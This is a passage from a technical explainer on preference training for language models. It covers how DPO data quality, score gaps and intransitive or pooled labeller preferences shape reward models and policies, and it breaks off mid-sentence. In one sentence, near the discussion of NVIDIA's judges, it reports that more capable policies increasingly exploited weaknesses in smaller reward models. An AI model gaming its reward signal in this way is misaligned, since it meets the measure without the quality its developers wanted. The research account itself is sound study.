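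Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the preferred response matters much more than the dispreferred one. One of their theorems describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt are drawn independently from distributions π_w and π_l, respectively.

For any two responses a and b, pairs with a preferred then occur in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and pairs with b preferred in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). The loss is lowest when the gap between the implicit rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies:

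$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

One policy satisfies this for every pair of responses:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore makes a response more likely if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones. This holds without the Bradley–Terry assumption. If β = 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the best policy matches the distribution of preferred responses.

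Suppose the reference model generates the egg responses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| Preferred responses (A, B, C, D) | Dispreferred responses (A, B, C, D) | Best policy (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% | 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 63%, 32%, 4%, 1% |
| 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% | 5%, 15%, 70%, 10% | 64%, 32%, 2%, 2% |
| 20%, 50%, 25%, 5% | 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 24%, 60%, 15%, 1% |

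The second row replaces most of the wrong answers (D) among the dispreferred responses with unhelpful ones (C). The policy hardly changes, because C and D are rare among the preferred responses, so their ratios are small either way. The third row makes the preferred responses worse, and the policy gets much worse.

The independence assumption rarely holds for pairs that a scorer has sorted. Suppose a developer samples two different egg responses at a time, with all six combinations equally common, and a scorer always ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. B is then preferred in two combinations and dispreferred in one, while C is preferred in one and dispreferred in two. According to the formula, training should multiply the odds of B over C by 4 when β = 1. But the scorer always prefers B to C, so the actual loss keeps falling however large those odds become. The formula gives the direction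 in which the pairs push the policy, but not how large the change will be.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a step of DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the pairs. The proof assumes each response has its own adjustable value, but in a real network responses share parameters.

### Varying one response at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their argument on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They gathered five responses to each prompt from several sources, scored them with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. The table shows their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the mean score on four other tests of mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness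 and following instructions.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Improving the preferred response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Lowering the dispreferred response from high to worst raised it by 2.9 points, even though this changed the reward score more. On the other four tests, the two changes had similar effects of 2.9 and 2.2 points. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, improving the preferred response mattered more on both measures.

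Improving the preferred response also widens the gap between the responses, so these results don't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Mean score of preferred response | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

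The first two datasets have the same preferred responses, as do the next two, and a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points in these comparisons. Better preferred responses added 8.7 points (first row to fifth) and 7.1 points (fourth to sixth) when the gap stayed roughly the same. This is the strongest evidence that, at least on AlpacaEval, the quality of the preferred response mattered more than the size of the gap.

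The dispreferred response hardly contributes when the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones always come from the current policy. Early in training, DPO gives every pair about the same weight, and pushing down a policy's own random samples by equal amounts has no effect on average, just as adding a constant to every score has none. Training then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback, against 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses.

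### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can improve a model using preferred responses from a weaker model, provided the dispreferred responses are weaker still. This implies that the quality of the preferred responses doesn't set a ceiling on what DPO can teach.

The simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used an average of 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as imitation would. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model began turning almost every word into a heading. Training it with the opposite preference reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at 6.1. The model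 had learned to add headings from the difference between the responses, and nothing in the data limited how many it should add.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as Pan and colleagues did, with the 271,000 prompts from Tülu 3's original preference data. The original recipe sampled responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took the preferred response from a small model and the dispreferred one from a smaller model of the same family, without using a judge. Their benchmark results are averages over 11 benchmarks.

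| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original data. The average slightly overstates how weak the small models were, because all three models that wrote the preferred responses were better than Tülu on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. GSM8K, the set of school math problems, is a better comparison. Qwen 1.5B solved 66.2% of them and Tülu solved 76.0%, but after training on Qwen's responses, Tülu solved 79.8%.

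Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, where a student and two teachers are linear classifiers with d weights each. They measure a classifier's strength by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. Write α₀ for the student's strength, and α_c and α_r for the strengths of the preferred and dispreferred teachers. After scaling each list of weights to length 1, let e₀ be the part of the student's weights at right angles to the ideal, and e_Δ the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. With suitable training settings, the student improves with high probability if

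$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

Suppose the student has a strength of 0.8 and classifies 80% of cases correctly, while the teachers have strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 and classify 60% and 53% correctly. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive because the better teacher is closer to the ideal, even though both are weak. The second term reduces the gain only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's. If those errors point in random directions, the condition fails about 14% of the time with 100 weights and about 0.03% of the time with 1,000. Training also has to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors. The bold headings show what can happen when training goes too far in one direction.

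### How wide should the gap be?

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Tülu's performance rose with the average score gap between preferred and dispreferred responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses also helped until they were about as good as Tülu's own, but made little difference beyond that.

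Two pairings made Tülu worse than it was before training. Both paired a preferred response from the largest model with a dispreferred one from the 32-billion-parameter or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when even the dispreferred response is much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

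He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT but sorted individual pairs by the gap between their two scores. They gathered responses from 17 open models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9, and trained each model on 30,000 pairs. Models trained on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 averaged 1.29 points higher across six benchmarks than models trained on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than models trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

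They then compared pairs with similar gaps but different quality. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. This supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion, with a different scorer and more benchmarks. The quality of the preferred responses may also explain part of the difference in results between gap sizes in the first test, which matched the number of pairs in each group but not the preferred responses' scores.

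He and colleagues added their rules one at a time, using 14,000 pairs. Preferring moderate gaps raised the average by only 0.45 points, and then requiring high scores raised it by another 1.36. The gap rule therefore looks less important when combined with the other rules than it did in the separate test.

The source of each response can matter as much as its score. He et al. paired responses from Tülu with responses from other models in three arrangements. The table shows average scores across three benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 16.9.

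| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Average |
|---|---|---|
| From either source | From the other source | 29.4 |
| Always from Tülu | Always from another model | 23.4 |
| Always from another model | Always from Tülu | 15.9 |

If one side of the pair always comes from the same model, the policy can lower its loss by learning that model's style instead of what makes a response better. In the last row, training also made the policy's own responses less likely, and the result was slightly worse than no training. Pan and colleagues used a similar setup without this decline, but they generated new dispreferred responses as the policy changed. He and colleagues used fixed responses from the starting model, so the updates that made those responses less likely didn't cancel out.

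### Where the findings agree and conflict

The advice about the dispreferred response conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies sampled different numbers of responses. Pan and colleagues got their best results with the worst of five responses, while Xiao and colleagues found that the worst of at least 200 was a bad choice. The worst of five usually falls inside the range that worked well for Xiao and colleagues, as does the worst of four in the LLM-jp-4 recipe. Pan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. This result fits the broad range in the 400-sample table.

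The disagreement about the preferred response depends partly on the measure. Pan and colleagues saw large effects on AlpacaEval and smaller ones elsewhere, while Geng and colleagues mostly report an average over 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval alone, results also varied widely across Geng and colleagues' weak datasets, from 15.8 when the preferred responses came from Qwen 1.5B to 36.1 when they came from Qwen 3B.

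Even so, Pan and colleagues overstate it when they say the preferred response sets a ceiling. Qwen 3B scored only 17.8 on AlpacaEval, half of what Tülu scored after training on its responses. Their own formula allows this, because it raises the ratio π_w/π_l to the power 1/β, which is 10 at their setting of β = 0.1, and that can concentrate the policy on the best of the preferred responses. A shared network can also generalize from the difference between two responses to better ones it never saw, as Tülu seems to have done.

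The results on very wide gaps are harder to reconcile. He and colleagues found that very wide gaps did substantial harm, while Pan and colleagues saw a small benefit and Geng and colleagues mostly saw no further change. The scales don't match, because Geng and colleagues' 0.55 is an average over many prompts, including some on which the smaller model wrote the better response, while He and colleagues' gap of 4 applies to each pair. A fair test would keep the preferred responses fixed, vary only the dispreferred ones, and report the gap in standard deviations for each prompt.

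All four studies found some loss from using pairs with narrow gaps, ranging from about a point in two of them to more than 13 points for Xiao and colleagues' pairs from the top of the range. A narrow gap in a scorer's own ratings makes its label unreliable. The advice to buy human labels for pairs with a small predicted gap covers a different case, because the label comes from a person rather than from the model that predicted the gap.

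A developer with four or five samples per prompt can pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and put more effort into the quality of the preferred responses. With hundreds of samples, the developer should avoid using the lowest-scoring response as the dispreferred one.

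## What if preferences do not fit a single score?

Reward models, DPO's implicit rewards and judges that mark responses out of ten all put the responses to a prompt on one scale. Under Bradley–Terry, such a scale can describe people's choices exactly only if their preferences are transitive, so that someone who usually prefers X to Y and Y to Z also usually prefers X to Z. The gap between two scores must also determine how often the higher-scoring response wins, whatever the two responses contain. Plackett–Luce adds the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which others the labeller sees.

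Even careful labellers' preferences can violate any of these conditions. Sampling several responses from one model makes some violations more likely, because the responses are often variations of each other.

### When a small difference is easy to see

Suppose a labeller likes egg responses A and B about equally, and A\* is a copy of A with a spelling mistake added. The labeller picks A over A\* 95% of the time, because the mistake is the only difference between them. The mistake hardly matters when either version is compared with B. The labeller picks A over B 55% of the time and A\* over B 50% of the time.

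These preferences are transitive, but no scores can reproduce them. A\* and B are tied, so they need equal scores, and A should then beat B as often as it beats A\*. With the same number of labels on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit is a compromise:

| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over A\* | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| A\* over B | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The fit exaggerates A's lead over B and puts B well ahead of A\*. Even if the labeller had preferred A\* to B, say 52% of the time, the fit would still have ranked B higher. A dataset full of pairs in which one response is a lightly edited copy of the other can therefore make a reward model penalise small flaws far too heavily.

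### Near-copies in a set of responses

Suppose the labeller picks A half the time and B half the time, and the developer adds A′, which gives the same advice as A in slightly different words. All three responses are equally good, so Plackett–Luce predicts that the labeller will pick each one a third of the time. But a labeller who sees the choice as one between a tip and a two-word answer may still pick B half the time and split the other half between A and A′. The odds of A over B would then fall from 1 to 0.5, although neither response has changed.

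Plackett–Luce gets this wrong because it assumes the labeller's errors on different responses are independent, but a labeller who overrates A will overrate A′ for the same reason.

The damage depends on the loss. Suppose the labeller ranks all three responses, always puts the two copies next to each other, and puts B first half the time and last half the time. The same rankings then lead to three different conclusions about A and B:

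| Loss | Fitted lead of B over A | Predicted share for B against A |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Plackett–Luce on the full ranking | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Pair splitting | 0 | 0.50 |

The best-of-three loss overrates B because A and A′ split the vote. The full-ranking loss underrates B because a labeller who puts A first always puts A′ second, so the loss counts B as losing twice. Pair splitting gets the right answer because it uses only how often B ranks above each of the others.

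With β = 0.5, a false lead of 0.69 would multiply the best policy's odds of producing B rather than A by four. Near-copies in a sample are usually versions of the policy's most common responses, so best-of-K labels tend to favour its less common ones. This may add some unintended variety. Removing near-copies before labelling avoids most of the problem and saves reading time.

### A cycle that no scores can reproduce

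Transitivity can fail when responses differ in several ways. Suppose a labeller cares about accuracy, brevity and warmth, and usually picks the response that is better on two of the three.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Brevity | Y | Z | X |
| Warmth | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on accuracy and warmth, Y beats Z on accuracy and brevity, and Z beats X on brevity and warmth. Suppose preferences are somewhat inconsistent, so X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 80%, and Z beats X 60%.

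Scores would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. This rules out every model in which the higher-scoring response wins more often, including Thurstone's. For Bradley–Terry, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states that scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every group of three responses, or equivalently, if the three odds multiply to 1. Here the odds are 2.33, 4 and 1.5, which multiply to 14.

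The best Bradley–Terry fit gives X and Y the same score and puts Z 0.41 below them:

| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Y over Z | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z over X | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fit gets the totals right, since X still wins 1.1 of its two comparisons on average. But it misses the preference for X over Y and predicts the wrong winner between Z and X, and more labels wouldn't fix either error.

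The same source splits any set of log-odds into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive, as in the spelling example.

### Telling a cycle from noise

Three labels can form a cycle by chance even if every response has a true score. If a labeller compares three equally good responses in separate pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A quarter of such triples will therefore produce a cycle. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, 12.7% will.

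Under Bradley–Terry, however, chance circles run equally often in both directions:

$$P(X\succ Y)\,P(Y\succ Z)\,P(Z\succ X)=P(Y\succ X)\,P(Z\succ Y)\,P(X\succ Z)$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, both sides equal 0.064. In the true cycle, the left side is 0.336 and the right side is 0.024. Someone who labels all three pairs many times can recognise a true cycle because one direction appears much more often than the other, but a single set of three labels gives almost no evidence either way.

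Most preference datasets can't show how often human preferences break the conditions. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, and a labeller who ranks a set must put it in order, which hides any cycle. Measuring a context effect would require showing labellers the same pair both alone and with other responses.

Language models are easier to test because they can judge every pair as many times as a researcher wants. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare all three pairs. They ran each comparison twice in both orders, at temperature 0, and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the averaged preferences were not transitive.

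| Difference in quality between the models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large between both neighbouring pairs | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Small between both neighbouring pairs | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures are close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the responses swapped places, so most of its cycles probably reflect the order of the responses rather than their content. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and averaging over both orders reduced its non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random. But some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the responses never changed its choice. These cycles are the most likely to be genuine, and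 Xu and colleagues attribute them to the judge weighing different criteria in different comparisons.

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models were similar in quality, as several samples from one policy usually are. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced its sensitivity to order but produced more cycles, and so did letting it declare ties. Both judges are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

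The cycles mostly disappeared when results were averaged. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. They did find smaller departures from Bradley–Terry. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, so under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo's should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72%.

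A cycle in a model's choices doesn't have to mean that any single judgment was incoherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that cycles can arise from mixing several orderings that are each transitive. A judge might favour accuracy in one sample and brevity in the next, for example. (Pooling labels from different people can have the same effect.)

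### Is the right order enough?

As mentioned earlier, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. If the true reward is r and the learned one is r̂, this means that for any two responses

$$\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)>0$$

They call this order consistency. Nobody can observe the true order, so they replace it with the labels. They assume that a labeller picks the better response with probability ξ, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the true gap grows. This covers both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. They then prove that a model that predicts the labels well must also get the true order mostly right. If it disagrees with no more than a share δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the size of the gap, it orders responses correctly at least this often:

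$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi^2+\varepsilon\,(1-\xi)^2$$

With ε = 0.1 and ξ = 0.95, that is 81% of the time. But with δ = 0.2, the model would have to predict 98% of the labels correctly, and even the weakest version of the theorem requires more than 85%. By the earlier estimate, a perfect reward model could predict at most 83.6% of InstructGPT's labels if labellers agreed equally often on every pair. The theorem shows why matching labels is a sensible aim, but it doesn't cover data as noisy as most human preferences.

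The argument holds in some cases where the link between gaps and probabilities fails. If labellers follow Thurstone and the developer fits Bradley–Terry, the order can still be right. But near-copies can reverse the order. If a labeller prefers A to B 55% of the time, adding A′, a near-copy of A, might leave B with 45% of the choices and A and A′ with 27.5% each, and the best-of-three loss would then score B above A. Under a KL penalty, as shown earlier, the policy depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order. The argument also assumes that every response has a true score, so it does not apply to a true cycle, where there is no order to recover.

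### Models that compare responses directly

The simplest alternative is a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and two responses together and predicts the probability that the first will be preferred. Since it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent the cycle exactly. It also doesn't predict choices from larger sets, so it doesn't need to assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Swapping the responses should turn a prediction of 0.7 into 0.3, which the developer can enforce by running the model in both orders and combining the two predictions.

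This flexibility is expensive, because the network has to run at least once for every pair. The general preference model, proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), avoids that by reading each response once and describing it with a list of numbers instead of a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) summarises the idea. The model combines the lists of two responses into a preference score s, and swapping the responses reverses its sign. With two numbers per response, written v = (v₁, v₂), the score can be

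$$s(y,y')=v_1v_2'-v_2v_1',\qquad P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(s(y,y')\big)$$

These values reproduce the cycle:

| Response | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0.847 |
| Z | −1.636 | −0.405 |

For X against Y, the score is 1 × 0.847 − 0 × 0 = 0.847, and σ(0.847) = 0.7. The other two scores are 1.386 and 0.405, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to v₁ − v₁′, the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model. Longer lists add more terms of the same kind and can represent more complicated patterns.

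*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built four cyclic datasets, of 216 to 363 examples each, from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching criteria between comparisons. One response might beat another on honesty, while the next comparison in the cycle used helpfulness. These datasets can be used to test whether a model can learn cycles, but not to measure how often cycles occur in ordinary labels.

### Solving the cycle as a game

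Without scores, "the response with the highest reward" no longer means anything. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks instead for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For a given prompt, the probability that policy π beats policy π′ is

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y}\sum_{y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

and the method looks for the policy with the best worst case:

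$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a game between two players who each choose a policy, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium. Any policy wins half its comparisons against itself, so the highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is 50%.

In the cycle, the policy generates X, Y and Z with probabilities $p_X$, $p_Y$ and $p_Z$. For no opponent to have an advantage, each response must win exactly half the time against this mixture. X's win rate is 20 points above 50% against Y and 10 points below it against Z, so $0.2p_Y = 0.1p_Z$. Y's win rate is 20 points below 50% against X and 30 points above it against Z, so $0.2p_X = 0.3p_Z$. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives $p_X = 1/2$, $p_Y = 1/6$ and $p_Z = 1/3$.

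The table shows how often three policies would win against an opponent that always generates the same response.

| Policy | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Half X, half Y | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The policy in the middle row generates only the two responses that Bradley–Terry ranks highest, each half the time. An opponent that always generates X beats it 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy generates Z, which Bradley–Terry ranks last, twice as often as Y.

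The two approaches can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, Bradley–Terry gives Y the highest score because Y beats Z so often. The Nash policy always generates X, because neither Y nor Z beats it more than half the time. This illustrates a point that Sun and colleagues attribute to Munos and colleagues, that maximizing a score can be a different goal from winning comparisons. X isn't obviously the better choice, since Y loses to X only 51% of the time and beats Z far more often than X does. But Bradley–Terry's choice depends on how often Z appears in the dataset, while the Nash policy depends only on the pairwise probabilities.

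An equilibrium is also harder to reach than a maximum. The best reply to X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X, so a policy that always switched to the best reply would never settle. Small steps and a KL penalty both limit this cycling. Biased labels distort an equilibrium just as they distort scores.

### Rewards from comparisons within a group

Developers already use pairwise judges in reinforcement learning, usually without solving a game. A common type is the generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and rates them. GRPO needs one reward for each sampled response, so the developer has to turn the judge's comparisons into rewards.

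The most thorough method compares every response with every other and averages each response's results. If the judge reports only winners, this average is the share of comparisons the response won. It estimates how often the response would beat the current policy's other responses, which is the quantity needed for self-play in the Nash game. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. For this reason, *IRPM* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of responses that can then score them one at a time.

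Three methods reduce the number of comparisons to about one per response. The judge can compare each response with a fixed response from outside the group, with one response from the group chosen as a pivot, or with the next response when the group is arranged in a circle.

| Method | Comparisons for N responses | N = 8 | N = 8, both orders | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N−1)/2 | 28 | 56 | 120 |
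| Fixed outside response | N | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Pivot from the group | N−1 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| Circle | N | 8 | 16 | 16 |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes comparing all pairs of responses to get high-quality training signals. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the pivot method, which compares each response with a randomly chosen pivot response, in both orders. It argues that rewards measured against the same response are more consistent than rewards from an equally small number of random pairs.

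*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the circular method in detail. NVIDIA used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as the judge, on pairs with known ratings. The judge lost reward for departing from those ratings or answering in the wrong format, and NVIDIA included each pair in both orders to discourage the judge from favoring one position. During policy training, each batch had 128 prompts with 16 responses each. Comparing all pairs would have taken 15,360 judgments per batch, while comparing each response only with the next one in the circle took 2,048.

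In each comparison, the judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the helpfulness scores are equal, the software adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second. Each response's reward is the average of its scores from two comparisons. For a circle of the four egg responses, the numbers might be:

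| Comparison | Helpfulness | Ranking | Scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 and 4 | 2 | 5.5 and 2.5 |
| B with C | 4 and 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| C with D | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| D with A | 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 and 5 |

The rewards are 5.25 for A, 3.25 for B, 2.5 for C and 1 for D, before the full recipe adjusts them for length. Every response appears once in each position, so a judge that always added half a point to the second response would raise all four rewards equally and leave the advantages unchanged. Oddly, the tie-breaker moves the equal helpfulness scores of A and B 3 points apart, while the unequal scores of B and C stay only 2 points apart.

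A response's reward in the circle can depend heavily on its neighbours. If the judge reported only winners and never made a mistake, the second-best of eight responses would get the same reward as the best 71% of the time, because it would win both its comparisons unless the two were neighbours. Helpfulness scores reduce this problem, because a mediocre response can beat a bad one and still get a 3.

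NVIDIA has since changed both the judge and the opponents. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. NVIDIA therefore built a larger judge, which can also follow written principles about what to look for. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA replaced the circle with a fixed opponent, comparing every sample with a response from Google's Gemma 4 31B. It averaged the judge's scores over separate rubrics. NVIDIA's account of the switch to a fixed opponent gives no reason for it and includes no comparison of the two methods.

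Comparing every sample with the same fixed opponent removes the luck of which opponent it gets in the circle. It also shows whether a whole group is better or worse than a known standard, although GRPO removes this information when it subtracts the group's average. But the choice of opponent can determine what the policy learns. If the reward is the probability of winning, a policy trained on the earlier cycle would learn to generate X against a fixed Y, Y against a fixed Z, and Z against a fixed X.

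Real judges show a milder version of this. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Fitting Bradley–Terry to comparisons between all the models gave a ranking closer to that of human voters, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4% after correcting for length. Small differences in win rate can change the order of closely matched models, so the 20% figure probably overstates the effect on training. The figure is also based on averages over 805 instructions, whereas a policy learns from single comparisons, which are much less reliable.

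Training with pairwise judges has produced better policies in at least one comparison. In *Think-RM* (2025), a policy trained with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.5%, while policies trained with four versions of a pairwise judge had win rates of 31.6% to 31.9%. But the judges generated written reasoning before each decision, which the Bradley–Terry model could not do, so the gain may come from the reasoning rather than from dropping the single score. A fair test would use the same reasoning judge both to score responses one at a time and to compare them in pairs.

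## What happens when labellers want different things?

A reward model's input is normally just the prompt and the response, not who supplied the label, and the developer trains it on everyone's labels together. If 55% of labels favour X over Y, training with the Bradley–Terry loss pushes X's score towards 0.20 above Y's, whether 55% of labellers firmly want X and the rest firmly want Y, or everyone is nearly indifferent. Pooling therefore treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared score. Careless errors and close calls may behave like such noise, but lasting differences in what people want don't, and they can change which response ranks first.

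### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Nobody makes mistakes. X beats Y by 55 to 45 and Z by the same margin, while everyone prefers Y to Z. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the results are:

| Response | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.550 | 0 |
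| Y | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Y comes first although most labellers prefer X, because Y beats Z every time, while X beats Z only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, Y's lead multiplies the best policy's odds of generating Y rather than X by about 200.

If labellers never compare Y with Z, X comes first, 0.20 ahead of both Y and Z. If they compare X with Y as often as X with Z, X and Y tie when one in 17 of all comparisons is between Y and Z, and Y leads when the share is higher. The choice of responses to compare therefore affects whose preference prevails.

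When a developer samples both responses from the model, the model's output probabilities determine this choice. If the samples are independent, Y overtakes X once the model generates Z more than 10% of the time, even though nobody ranks Z first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises RLHF for the same sensitivity, with an example in which the pooled preferences of three groups of annotators form a cycle.

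The ranking also depends on how the developer handles repeated labels. If several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, X wins both its contests and comes first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

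Y isn't obviously the wrong choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of labellers rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe the pooled score as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which may reward bland responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar result counterintuitive. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins on points because nobody ranks it last.

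### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions for a particular batch of labels. They prove that, whatever the hidden context, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to another response.

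The reason lies in the pushes on each score described earlier. At the best fit, these pushes cancel, so each response wins as often as the model predicts:

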